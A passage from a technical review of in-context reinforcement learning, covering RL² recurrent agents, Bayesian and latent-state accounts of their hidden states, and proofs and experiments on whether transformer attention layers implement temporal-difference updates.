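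In another variant, the network received the TD error as an input in place of the reward. Raising or lowering this input shifted the network's choices much as stimulating or blocking dopamine had shifted rats' choices. Since the weights were fixed, the signal must have acted through the network's activity. This shows that a recurrent network can learn from TD errors it receives as input, but not that it computes them itself when it receives rewards instead.

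### Model-based choices from model-free training

The most discussed result came from the two-step task, where the network tended to switch its first choice after a reward that followed a rare transition, as a model-based learner would. Yet the outer loop used an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy using TD errors and never builds a model of the environment.

The two loops can run different algorithms, so there is no contradiction. The outer loop reinforces weights that lead to more reward, and these include weights that make the network switch its first choice after a rewarded rare transition. The second-stage state that each first choice usually led to also stayed the same throughout training, so the weights could store it. Within a task, the network only had to learn which second-stage state currently gave more reward.

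Wang and Kurth-Nelson also computed TD errors from the network's value output. The errors predicted by a model-based algorithm explained 89% of the variance in the network's TD errors, and those predicted by a model-free algorithm explained almost none of the rest. This shows that the network's value estimates reflected the transitions. But because Wang and Kurth-Nelson calculated the TD errors from the output, the result doesn't show that the network itself used TD errors to learn within the task.

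They also do not show that the network planned. Akam and colleagues had identified two non-planning strategies. The first, reward-as-cue, earned less than the network and fitted its choices worse. The second, the latent-state strategy, tracks the probability that each second-stage state is the better one. It fitted the choices about as well as planning did, and Wang and Kurth-Nelson could not rule it out.

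They therefore built a harder test, with 32 states and fixed transitions. In each episode they shuffled the rewards among the states, showed the network their new positions and gave it five steps to process them before its first move. There were over a billion possible arrangements, too many to memorise. The network came close to the optimal score on new arrangements, and it beat both an agent that headed straight for the largest reward and one that used the successor representation. Its value estimates became more accurate during the five steps. This is much better evidence of planning than the two-step result, but the task tests a different ability, because the network received the rewards as input instead of discovering them by trial and error.

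### Do hidden states hold beliefs?

The latent-state strategy is a simple case of a more general account. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) proposed that the hidden state acts as a belief, or posterior, over the possible tasks. They compared an RL² agent with a control agent. They erased the control agent's memory after each episode, but gave it the task's identity from the second episode on. The two agents performed similarly on a bandit with one rewarded arm and in a corridor with a goal at one end.

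These tasks are too easy to distinguish a belief about the task from a memory of the winning arm or the goal's location, because the first episode reveals which task it is. Alver and Precup's account is more useful for explaining failures. For example, other researchers had trained an RL² agent to make a simulated ant robot run forwards, and it could not learn to run backwards. Under this account, that failure is expected because the agent had never trained on running backwards and could not form a useful belief about that task.

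Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the Bayesian account more directly, on 14 tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could calculate. Ten were prediction tasks, such as estimating the chance of heads on the next flip of a biased coin, and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They compared the network's probabilities with the optimal ones in the prediction tasks. They compared total rewards in the bandits, because several policies can be optimal. In both kinds of task, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agent, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

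Identical behaviour can come from different computations. For example, two programs could always give the same estimate of a coin's chance of heads, even if one keeps running counts of heads and tails and the other stores every flip and recounts the full list each time.

To compare the computations, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if a map $\phi$ assigns to every state of $N$ a state of $M$ so that two conditions hold:

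- If an input moves $N$ from $s$ to $s'$, the same input moves $M$ from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(s')$.
- For every input, $N$ in state $s$ and $M$ in state $\phi(s)$ give the same output.

The test goes beyond behaviour because the two memories must correspond after every input. In the coin example, the program with counts can simulate the one with the list, since every list determines its counts. The reverse fails because heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, and $\phi$ can't map the same counts to two different lists.

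Trained networks have continuous states, so Mikulik and colleagues looked for an approximate match. They fed both agents the same inputs, compressed the recurrent network's hidden state to as many dimensions as the Bayesian agent's statistics, and trained a small neural network to serve as $\phi$. Mapping the recurrent network's states onto the Bayesian agent's produced only small errors in both states and outputs. When they mapped the Bayesian agent's states onto the recurrent network's, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. They suspect that the recurrent networks, like the program with the list, kept some information about the order of events that the Bayesian agent discards.

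The successful direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because $\phi$ is in effect a non-linear probe that reads the Bayesian statistics from the hidden state. If the probe is accurate and the two agents already behave alike, their outputs will match almost automatically. On the bandits, even untrained networks often matched the Bayesian states about as well as trained ones. The researchers attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network gives nearly every history its own state, from which a flexible map can recover the counts.

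A more demanding test runs in the reverse direction. It constructs a hidden state from the Bayesian statistics alone and checks whether the network's own output layer then gives the right answer. This is the closest the study comes to an intervention. The match was imperfect in this direction, although the compression may account for some of the error. The evidence suggests that the network tracks the statistics a Bayesian agent needs, and that its hidden state also retains some information about the order of events.

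Whether an agent learns Bayes-optimal behaviour also depends on what the outer loop maximises. A Bayes-optimal agent considers only expected return, but *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the training procedure to produce agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge.

### How the state moves

A hidden state with hundreds of dimensions is hard to interpret. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained much smaller networks, often with one to four units, to predict the choices of individual people and animals. These networks often predicted choices better than standard cognitive models did, and they are small enough to plot. For two actions, the plot shows how much the current preference, $L = \log(P(A_1)/P(A_2))$, changes after each kind of outcome, as a function of $L$ itself.

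Different algorithms produce different patterns in these plots. In a task where one action is good and the other bad, with occasional reversals, a Bayesian learner treats a failure on one action the same as a reward on the other, as the one-number rule does. A model-free learner doesn't, and repeated failures move it towards indifference. The two also respond differently when they strongly prefer one action and the other gives a reward. The model-free learner's preference changes a lot because the prediction error is large, while the Bayesian learner's changes little because its prior is strong. A one-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices looked more like the model-free learner.

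Ji-An and colleagues then applied the method to a recurrent network trained for reward on a two-step task. The network's plot resembled that of a Bayesian learner with a single belief and differed from those of model-based reinforcement learning. At least for this task, this favours the latent-state explanation that Wang and Kurth-Nelson had left open. The plot also differed from those of animals doing the same task, which is evidence against the network as a detailed model of how animals learn.

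The network matched the Bayesian learner closely but not exactly. For a given preference and outcome, the Bayesian learner always changes its preference by the same amount, but the network's change also depended on earlier inputs. Ji-An and colleagues call this a history effect, and it fits the suspicion that Mikulik's networks retained the order of events. Before training had converged, the network resembled none of the known cognitive models, so a poorly trained network may not be running any of the algorithms those models describe.

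Other work on hidden-state dynamics is more informative about what happens after learning. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained RL²-style agents on mazes and video games, using several architectures and two kinds of outer training loop. Once an agent had solved a task, its hidden state followed nearly the same closed loop in every episode and returned to it after a small disturbance. Repeating a route gives the network the same inputs each time, which helps keep the state on the loop. This helps explain how an agent retains a solution, but many different algorithms for finding the goal could end in the same loop. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists which algorithms training discovers as an open question.

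### What changes in a transformer

A recurrent network has to compress the past into a hidden state of fixed size, and it can't recover what it discards. A transformer can access the keys and values of earlier tokens as long as those tokens stay in the context. It doesn't have to select which transitions to store, so it can attend to one from a hundred steps ago when a new reward makes that transition relevant. A transformer therefore has less need for compact running counts, and finding none in its activations would be weak evidence against a Bayesian account.

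A recurrent network can make a hundred updates in a hundred steps, each starting from the result of the last. In a transformer, each layer uses only what the layer below computed at the current and earlier positions, so a chain of dependent computations can't have more stages than the network has layers, however long the context is. The transformer's actions do re-enter the context, and later computations can build on them, but a choice among four actions carries at most two bits.

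Depth doesn't limit reward counting, because one attention layer can add up evidence from the whole record at once. Online TD learning is harder to fit into the available layers, because each correction builds on the last and a 15-layer transformer can't run a hundred of them in sequence. Sweeps over the whole record avoid this problem, since each takes only about one layer. A transformer can also reuse results stored at earlier tokens, as Fang and Rajan found in their maze-solving transformers, but later rewards can't change those stored results.

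## How attention layers can compute temporal-difference updates

One attention layer can carry out one TD sweep over a record of transitions. Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved this for linear attention by writing down the weights. Their network evaluates a fixed policy. It receives the record and one further state, the query, and outputs an estimate of the query's value. The proof predicts exactly what each token should contain after each layer.

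### The prompt and the weights

Suppose the record runs from state $S_0$ to state $S_n$. Write $\phi_j$ for the features of $S_j$, a list of $d$ numbers, and $\phi_q$ for the features of the query. The input has one column for each transition and a last column for the query:

$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} \phi_0 & \phi_1 & \cdots & \phi_{n-1} & \phi_q \\ \gamma\phi_1 & \gamma\phi_2 & \cdots & \gamma\phi_n & 0 \\ R_1 & R_2 & \cdots & R_n & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

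Each transition's column contains the features of a state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. The weights of layer $\ell$ are almost all zero:

$$P_\ell = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q_\ell = \begin{bmatrix} -C_\ell^\top & C_\ell^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The rows and columns of these blocks match the three parts of the input. $C_\ell$ can be any $d \times d$ matrix. The simplest choice is $\alpha_\ell I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the number $\alpha_\ell$ is a step size.

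Because $P_\ell$ has a single 1 in its corner, the layer changes only the bottom row of the input, and the features above stay fixed. Call the bottom entry of column $j$ $y_j$. Multiplying out $Z^\top Q Z$ gives the attention score between columns $i$ and $j$, and the layer's effect is

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j + \frac1n \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} y_i\, \phi_i^\top C_\ell^\top (\gamma \phi_{j+1} - \phi_j).$$

Now define a vector $w$ that starts at zero and changes at each layer by $\frac1n C_\ell \sum_i y_i \phi_i$. The layer then adds the change in $w$, multiplied by $(\gamma\phi_{j+1} - \phi_j)$, to each $y_j$. Since $y_j$ started as the reward $R_{j+1}$, after $\ell$ layers it equals

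$$y_j = R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_\ell^\top \phi_{j+1} - w_\ell^\top \phi_j = \delta_j,$$

which is the TD error of that transition. Putting $\delta_j$ in place of $y_j$ in the definition of $w$ gives

$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell + \frac1n\, C_\ell \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \delta_j\, \phi_j .$$

This is one step of batch TD(0), the basic form of TD learning that earlier sections described.

The query column follows the same rule, but its reward and next-state features are zero. Its bottom entry, which is the bottom-right entry of the matrix, is therefore $0 + 0 - w_\ell^\top \phi_q$. This is the negative of the estimated value, so the network flips its sign to produce the output. Without the mask $M$, the update would treat the query column as an observed transition.

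With $\gamma = 0$, the update becomes gradient descent on the squared error in predicting rewards. Earlier work had found that linear attention can perform this kind of gradient descent. With $\gamma$ above zero, TD is not gradient descent, because it ignores the effect of $w$ on the next state's estimate. Wang, Blaser and colleagues therefore needed a new proof.

The coefficients $w$ do not appear anywhere in the matrix. The context columns hold TD errors, and the only value estimate is in the query column. A probe for each state's value at that state's own token could therefore fail on a network that was running TD perfectly. The rewards are also hard to find after the first layer, because the TD errors have overwritten them.

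### Two states, worked through

Suppose that state A always leads to B with a reward of 0, and B always leads back to A with a reward of 1. The discount is 0.5, and the record contains each transition once. The features are one-hot, meaning that each state has its own coordinate, so $\phi_A = (1,0)$ and $\phi_B = (0,1)$, and the two entries of $w$ are simply $V(A)$ and $V(B)$. With $C = I$, the layers produce these numbers:

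| Layers completed | $V(A)$ | $V(B)$ | TD error, A to B | TD error, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.906 | 0.203 | 0.219 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0 | 0 |

In the first layer, only the transition out of B has a TD error, so only $V(B)$ rises. That rise creates a TD error of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ on the transition from A to B, and the second layer uses this error to raise $V(A)$. From then on, each state's estimate affects updates to the other's.

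Value therefore spreads back one step per layer. With one-hot features, a three-layer network cannot use a reward more than three transitions ahead, however often the route appears in the record. Value can spread faster when states share features, because correcting the estimate for one state immediately changes the estimates for the others.

The number of layers needed also depends on the step size. Here each state accounts for half of the record, so the factor $1/n$ moves each estimate halfway to its target in each layer. After 15 layers the estimates are 0.653 and 1.320, close to the limit. In a larger environment, a state that makes up 5% of the record would move only 5% of the way per layer, and 15 layers would take it 54% of the way even if its target never changed. A larger $C$ can compensate. With $C = 2I$, the estimates in the two-state example are (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1.25)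 after the first three layers, and the largest error halves every layer. But $C$ is part of the fixed weights, so the same $C$ has to work for every task.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang worked out how fast the error shrinks in an ideal case. They used one-hot features, dropped the factor $1/n$, and listed every state exactly once. In place of an observed next state, each column contained the expected features of the next state, which are its transition probabilities. Each layer then computes

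$$w(s) \leftarrow r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, w(s'),$$

and after $L$ layers the error is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest true value. At a discount of 0.9, the 30 layers in their experiments reduce this bound to about 4%. At 0.99, reaching 5% would take about 300 layers.

They acknowledge that such a prompt can hardly exist in practice, since it gives the network a complete model of the environment. With sampled transitions, adding layers brings the estimates closer to the batch TD solution for those transitions, which can be far from the true values if there are few of them.

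A transformer can get around the depth limit by generating intermediate tokens. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026), a linear transformer generates a series of tokens before its answer and performs one batch TD update on the context with each token, so the number of updates depends on the number of tokens. The error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the amount of data.

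### Other algorithms from small changes

Wang, Blaser and colleagues derived three other methods of policy evaluation by making small changes to the construction, but left open whether training would produce them.

The residual gradient method minimises the squared TD error, so it accounts for how $w$ affects both states in a transition. It replaces $\phi_j$ in the update with $\phi_j - \gamma\phi_{j+1}$. To implement it, the second row of $Q_\ell$ changes from zeros to $(C_\ell^\top, -C_\ell^\top, 0)$. In the two-state example, the reward from B pushes $V(B)$ up and $V(A)$ down, because lowering the next state's value also reduces the positive TD error. After one layer, the estimates are $-0.25$ for A and 0.5 for B. Reading the estimates after the first layer could therefore distinguish this method from TD, although both eventually reach the same values in this example.

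TD($\lambda$) applies each TD error to the state just left and, with decreasing weight, to earlier states. To compute this, the attention layer only needs a different mask, with powers of $\lambda$ instead of zeros below the diagonal. Replacing $\lambda$ with $\gamma\lambda$ in the paper's mask gives standard TD($\lambda$), in which the weight decays by $\gamma\lambda$ per step.

With the standard mask and $\lambda = 1$, the first layer sums the full discounted return that followed each visit, as a Monte Carlo method does. In the two-state example, $V(A)$ reaches 0.25 after one layer instead of staying at 0. The limit of one step back per layer therefore comes from TD(0), since attention with a suitable mask can carry a reward back over the whole record in a single layer.

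Average-reward TD has no discount and compares each reward with the average so far. Computing its update requires two attention heads and an extra input row for working memory. One head contributes the rewards minus their running average, and the other contributes the differences between the estimated values of successive states. Both write to the memory row, so the original rewards remain available to every layer.

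A one-layer network can also implement TD with simpler weights. Since $w$ starts at zero, the first TD errors equal the rewards, so the network gives the same output if $Q_0$ ignores the next states. A one-layer network therefore cannot provide evidence of bootstrapping, because TD involves no bootstrapping at that depth.

### From inner products to similarity

A linear estimate is too simple for many environments. In He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, the construction keeps the TD errors in the bottom row but replaces the inner product of two states with an exponential similarity, or kernel:

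$$\kappa(x, y) = \exp(x^\top y / \tau).$$

The width $\tau$ controls how quickly similarity falls as states become less alike. A TD error at one state now changes the value estimates at all other states in proportion to their similarity to that state, so the value function can curve.

This change requires a second attention head. To update a transition's TD error, a layer needs the discounted change in the next state's value minus the change in the current state's value. Linear attention gets both from one score, because the inner product with $\gamma\phi_{j+1} - \phi_j$ is the difference of two inner products. Once the score is exponentiated, one head has to handle the current state and another the next state, because the exponential of a difference is not the difference of two exponentials.

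The query column has no next state, so He and colleagues fill the gap with a padding state. In the linear version, a padding state with zero features has a value of zero. Here its similarity to every state is $\exp(0) = 1$, so it gets a value of its own, which shifts every output up or down by the same amount. This offset does not affect comparisons between states. He and colleagues argue that it also cancels in the TD error, but a fraction $1 - \gamma$ of it remains when the discount $\gamma$ is below 1.

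They tested the construction with hand-set weights, training only the scale of each layer's update. In an artificial environment with a two-dimensional state, the construction used 30 layers and 32 sampled transitions to reproduce the shape of the value function almost exactly, with a mean error of 0.00034 after they removed the offset. They also tested it on five families of simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld. The TD error fell in all five, while the linear version did poorly.

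Networks tuned on one task family mostly worked on the others, but none transferred to a button-pressing family, which needed a very different kernel width. This fits a limit of the construction, whose weights fix the kernel width $\tau$, since a width that suits smooth value functions will blur sharp ones. The MetaWorld evidence is weaker than the evidence from the artificial test because it uses TD errors instead of value errors and covers only states early in each episode.

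### Attention weights that sum to one

Standard attention also divides each exponential score by the sum of all of them. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, found the algorithm that results, and call it weighted softmax TD. Let $x(s)$ be the features of state $s$. When the network updates $s$, the $k$-th transition, which starts in $S_{k-1}$, receives the weight

$$K_k(s) = \frac{\exp\big(x(s)^\top x(S_{k-1})\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\big(x(s)^\top x(S_{m-1})\big)},$$

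and the value estimate changes by the weighted average of the TD errors:

$$v_{\ell+1}(s) = v_\ell(s) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} K_k(s)\,\big[R_k + \gamma\, v_\ell(S_k) - v_\ell(S_{k-1})\big].$$

If a state's attention weight falls entirely on its own visits, the update moves its estimate all the way to the average target for that state. If the weight spreads evenly over the record, every state receives the same correction.

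The input has a column for each state in the record, with the query last. Below the features and the reward are two memory rows, which start at zero. After $\ell$ layers, the column for $S_{k-1}$ contains $x(S_{k-1})$, $R_k$, $\gamma v_\ell(S_k)$ and $v_\ell(S_{k-1})$. The next layer then works as follows:

1. The value matrix adds the reward to the discounted next-state value and subtracts the current value, which gives the TD error in each column.
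2. The current-value head averages these errors with the softmax weights and adds the result to the current value.
3. The next-value head makes the same calculation, takes the result from the column to the right, multiplies it by $\gamma$, and adds it to the discounted next-state value.

Both memory rows are then up to date for the next layer. The network stores values directly, so its output needs no minus sign. A probe should also work better here than on the linear construction, because each context token contains the value estimate for its own state.

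The third step shifts the head's output by one column after the softmax, which ordinary attention does not do. Xie and colleagues show that their two heads are equivalent to a single softmax head followed by a fixed shift operation borrowed from video models. Their result removes the assumption of linear attention but adds a component that most transformers lack.

Softmax attention also changes the algorithm, because its weights cannot reproduce the scores in the linear construction. Liang and Lai similarly note that a softmax head cannot represent the SARSA update exactly. Weighted softmax TD is still a workable way to evaluate a policy. In a 15-layer network with hand-set weights, the average error over 300 random tasks fell as the context grew.

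### How distinct the states must be

In the two-state example, softmax mixes the states together. With the same one-hot features, a state's score is 1 with itself and 0 with the other state, so softmax puts $e/(e+1)$, or 73%, of the weight on the state's own visit and 27% on the other state's. The estimates after the first three layers are (0.27, 0.73), (0.45, 1.05) and (0.55, 1.20).

State A now gains value in the first layer, before any information about where it leads could have reached it, only because the network treats it as somewhat similar to B. In a softmax network, an early rise in a state's value may therefore reflect either a path to a rewarded state or a resemblance to one.

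Xie and colleagues proved that the errors shrink with depth if each state puts enough weight on its own visits. Let $m$ be that share for state $s$. One layer turns the old errors into new ones in three ways:

- A fraction $1 - m$ of the state's own error remains.
- Errors at other states leak in through the remaining weight, which also totals $1 - m$.
- Errors in next-state values enter with a total weight of $\gamma$.

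In the worst case these all add up, and the new error is at most $2(1-m) + \gamma$ times the largest old error. This factor is below 1 when

$$m > \frac{1+\gamma}{2}.$$

The proof requires a small margin above this threshold. At a discount of 0.5, more than 75% of each state's weight must be on its own visits. The threshold rises to 95% at a discount of 0.9 and 99.5% at 0.99.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, because it assumes a worst case in which errors add up, when they may partly cancel. In the two-state example, the share is 73%, just below the required 75%, but the estimates still converge to the correct values, and the error roughly halves in each layer.

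When states have similar features, the network needs more layers to estimate the difference between their values accurately. Suppose that A and B had such similar features that each put only 51% of its weight on its own visit. The average of their estimated values would still converge quickly, but the difference between the estimates would start at zero, and each layer would close only 3% of the remaining gap to the correct difference. After 15 layers, the estimates would be about 0.88 and 1.12, when the true values are 0.67 and 1.33.

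High shares require well-separated features. With ten equally common states and a discount of 0.9, a state's score with itself must exceed its score with each of the others by more than 5.1. One-hot features of length 1 give a gap of 1 and a share of 23%. Rare states need larger gaps because common states contribute more terms to the sum. For example, a state that makes up 1% of the record needs a gap of about 7.5. Larger features or larger query and key weights can produce these gaps.

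Sharper attention also limits generalisation. A similarity kernel is useful because it can estimate the value of an unfamiliar state from similar ones, which matters most in environments where an agent rarely sees the same state twice. At a discount of 0.9, the condition leaves less than 5% of the weight for those similar states. The theorem also assumes a finite set of states, all of which appear in the record. Its guarantee therefore covers networks that work almost like a lookup table, and we can conclude little from it about generalisation to unfamiliar states.

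Even when the condition holds, the bound guarantees only slow progress. At a discount of 0.9, it shrinks by less than 5% per layer, so after 15 layers it still allows about 46% of the initial error. A second term in the bound falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with context length $n$. Extra layers cannot reduce this term, because it reflects how well the record represents the environment.

### What the constructions take for granted

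All of these networks receive data already arranged to suit the computation. The linear construction needs a state, its successor and the reward in a single column, so when states, actions and rewards arrive as separate tokens, earlier layers must combine them. The softmax construction does not store the next state's features, but it needs consecutive states to be in neighbouring columns.

The context columns can also attend to later columns, which the causal attention of language models does not allow. Causal attention would change the result of the linear construction in the two-state example. The column for the transition from A to B comes first, so it could never receive the information that B leads to a reward. Its TD error and $V(A)$ would both stay at 0 at any depth. If A appeared again later in the record, the new column could use the earlier reward, and the network would behave more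 like online TD.

The linear construction takes the discount $\gamma$ from the prompt, so the same weights work for any discount. The two kernel constructions put $\gamma$ in the attention heads, so a task with a different discount would need different weights.

The features also come from outside these layers. A linear estimate can be accurate only if the value function is close to a weighted sum of the features, and the softmax version needs features that distinguish states. In the two-state example, one-hot features make the task much easier by identifying exactly which visits belong to the same state. A network that reads images or text would have to compute suitable features before these layers could use them.

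All of these constructions evaluate a fixed policy and assume that the record comes from that policy. But an agent that improves in context leaves a record of many policies. TD over the whole record would estimate values for a mixture of them, and could undervalue a state from which the agent has only recently learned to reach the goal. Control needs updates that allow for better actions than those in the record. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) gives one such construction, in which a softmax layer averages over possible next actions, favouring those with high estimated values, and a linear layer then makes the TD update.

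## Whether training produces the temporal-difference weights

The constructions don't show whether training would produce such weights. Many other weights might give decent value estimates, and the TD weights follow a very specific pattern in which almost all entries are zero. Wang, Blaser and colleagues therefore trained small linear-attention networks from random initial weights and compared the trained weights with the construction entry by entry.

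### Training on random chains

The tasks were random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard environment for testing value estimation. The chain has ten states in a row. From most states the process moves one or two states forward, and from the last it can jump to any state. Each task had new transition probabilities and gave each state a new reward and four new features, all between −1 and 1. With only four features for ten states, a linear estimate usually can't match the true values exactly.

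The network receives 30 transitions and a query state, and outputs an estimate of the query's value. Training applies ordinary TD to the network's own weights $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[R + \gamma\,\mathrm{TF}_\theta(Z') - \mathrm{TF}_\theta(Z)\big]\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{TF}_\theta(Z).$$

Here $\mathrm{TF}_\theta(Z)$ is the output for the prompt $Z$, $R$ is the reward on leaving the query state, and $Z'$ is the prompt one step later, whose query is the next state. The discount is 0.9.

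The main network had three layers that shared one pair of matrices, $P$ and $Q$. With four features, each matrix is nine by nine, so the network had 162 weights, all free to change during training. The construction uses only nine of these: the corner of $P$ and two diagonals of four entries in $Q$. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained the network from 30 random starts. Each run covered 4,000 tasks, with about 320 updates per task, and took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor.

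### The learned weights

The trained matrices closely matched the construction with $C = I$. In $P$, only the bottom-right entry grew. In $Q$, the diagonal entries of the upper-left block approached −1 and those of the upper-right block approached +1. The average absolute size of the remaining weights also stayed near zero, so large errors of opposite sign were not canceling out in the average over 30 runs.

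These values are relative because the researchers divided each matrix by its largest entry before plotting it. They also flipped the signs of both matrices where necessary, which doesn't affect the computation because $P$ and $Q$ act only as a product. The rescaling removes the step size, so the plots show which algorithm the layers implement but not how far it moves the estimates in each layer.

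The researchers also compared outputs. They trained only the construction's step size and ran it on the same contexts as the trained networks. The value estimates were nearly identical for networks with one to four layers and for a larger case with eight features, 20 states and 60 transitions.

With one layer, training ended at the simpler weights described earlier, which ignore the next states, and the upper-right block of $Q$ stayed at zero. The query has no next state, so at that depth the block never affects the output and the TD update does not move it away from zero. With more layers the block does affect the output, and its nonzero values at two, three and four layers are the best evidence of bootstrapping in the trained networks.

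### Where the match weakens

The trained weights matched the construction more cleanly when the layers shared them. When each of the three layers had its own matrices, the outputs still came close to those of batch TD within a few hundred tasks, but only the first layer's weights closely resembled the construction. The upper-right diagonal faded in the deeper layers. Wang, Blaser and colleagues suggest that the layers took on slightly different roles.

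The fading in the last layer has a simpler explanation. Only the query's output is used after that layer, so its upper-right block has no effect, as in a one-layer network. This doesn't explain the fading in the middle layer, because the last layer still uses the middle layer's TD errors. Most transformers in practical use have separate weights in each layer, so the looser match is more relevant to them.

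This study's evidence for softmax attention is purely behavioural. The value estimates of a trained three-layer softmax network stayed close to those of linear batch TD. But the two responded differently to small changes in the query's features, which is unsurprising because a softmax network's output isn't linear in those features. They responded more alike when the researchers generated tasks whose true values were linear in the features.

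The pattern held with more complicated dynamics. In CartPole, a simulated cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The researchers varied the masses, the pole's length and gravity from task to task, and used a policy that pushed the cart at random. After training on 10,000 tasks with contexts of 250 transitions, a three-layer linear network again had the TD weights, with some noise. The features and rewards were still random numbers, so only the transitions came from CartPole.

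Variety in the training tasks seems to matter more. When either the dynamics or the features stayed the same in every task, Wang, Blaser and colleagues did not observe the TD weights. They don't report what those networks learned. Training may have stored the shared structure in the networks' weights. For example, if the transitions never change, each state's value is always the same weighted sum of the rewards, so a network depends less on the record to compute it.

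However, the TD weights did appear in a later experiment by Wang, Chandra and Zhang, even though every task used the same one-hot features. That experiment also gave the network each state's true transition probabilities and used 30 layers, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

The same training failed with a recurrent network. Its error fell over the first 1,000 tasks, but in later tests its estimates got worse as the context grew, whereas in-context learning should improve them. Wang, Blaser and colleagues also proved that a linear recurrent network can't run TD, because its output is a weighted sum of its inputs and TD has to multiply them together. The network they trained was non-linear, so the proof doesn't cover it, but it had only four hidden units per layer, fewer than the nine numbers in each transition. Larger recurrent networks learn from reward in context, so the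 network's small size may explain this failure.

### Weights that training does not leave

Wang, Blaser and colleagues also proved a limited result about the training process. It concerns an invariant set, meaning a set of weights that training never leaves once it has entered. For a one-layer network, the set contains all weights of the form

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \eta \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} c\,I & 0 & 0 \\ c' I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

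where $\eta$, $c$ and $c'$ can be any numbers. The theorem replaces the noisy updates with their average over tasks and records. It assumes that the features are independent of the transitions and rewards, and that their distribution stays the same if someone reorders the features or flips the sign of any of them. Independent features drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 satisfy this.

The proof relies on these symmetries:

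1. Inside the set, the output depends on the features only through inner products, so flipping the sign of every feature leaves it unchanged. The updates to the other weights in the bottom row of $P$ do change sign. Flipped and unflipped features are equally likely, so these updates average to zero.
2. Flipping one feature at a time shows in the same way that the off-diagonal entries of the two blocks in $Q$ receive no update on average.
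3. Reordering the features shows that all entries on a block's diagonal receive the same update, so each block remains a multiple of the identity.

The set contains much more than TD. If $c'$ is not zero, the network credits part of each reward to the state that came after it, which TD does not do. Even with $c' = 0$, the step size can be zero or negative. The set also includes the network whose weights are all zero, which outputs a value of 0 for every state.

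Random starting weights almost never lie in the set, and the theorem doesn't establish that training moves them towards it, since an invariant set can repel nearby weights as well as attract them. The symmetry argument would also work if the training target were the full return instead of a TD target, so it can't explain why training produces one algorithm rather than another. The theorem also covers only one layer, so it doesn't apply to the networks in which bootstrapping appeared.

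### Weights that attain the lowest loss

Wang, Chandra and Zhang extended the theory to deep networks by proving that the TD weights are a global minimiser, meaning that no other weights have a lower loss. TD training doesn't descend any ordinary loss, so they had to choose one. They used the norm of the expected update,

$$J(\theta) = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{TF}_\theta(Z)\,]\,\big\|_1,$$

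where $\delta$ is the TD error in the training update. $J$ can't be negative, and it is zero wherever the average update is zero. A global minimiser of this loss is therefore a resting point of training. Some specialised TD methods minimise $J$ directly, but the method that trained these networks does not.

The theorem holds in the limit of infinite depth, under several restrictions:

- All layers share the same weights.
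- $P$ is zero outside its bottom row, and its bottom-right entry is fixed at 1. The last row and column of $Q$ are zero.
- Features are one-hot, and the prompt lists every state once with its exact transition probabilities.

With the TD weights, the expected TD error shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^L$ as the number of layers $L$ grows, while the gradient grows no faster than about $L^2$, so their product goes to zero. At a discount of 0.9, the leading part of the bound on this product, $\tfrac{1}{2}(L^2+L)\gamma^L$, is 4.4 at three layers and about 20 at 30 layers, and it falls below 1 only after about 75. The bound may be far from tight, but it does not explain what happened in three-layer networks.

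Xie and colleagues proved a similar theorem for their softmax construction. It again assumes shared layers and a restricted pattern of weights, and it adds the earlier condition that each state puts most of its attention on its own visits, now for every task in training. The context has to become infinitely long before the depth does, because one term in the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{L\,(2+\gamma)^{2L}}{n}.$$

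At a discount of 0.9, the numerator is about 1,800 for three layers and about $10^{15}$ for 15 layers, so the bound is informative for a 15-layer network only if the record is impractically long.

Xie and colleagues also trained three-layer softmax networks on Boyan's chain, but left much less to training than in the linear experiment. They built in the operation that shifts values between columns and fixed most weights at zero so that the networks couldn't overwrite their features or rewards, which left 30 trainable weights. After training, the networks added the reward and the next state's value and subtracted the current value, and their attention scores depended mainly on matching features.

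However, the published weights come from the point in each of five runs where they most resembled the construction. The training curves also stop there, so they don't show whether the weights stayed close to the construction afterwards. Loosening one of the restrictions gave similar results, but in that test the researchers also pushed each position's attention towards itself.

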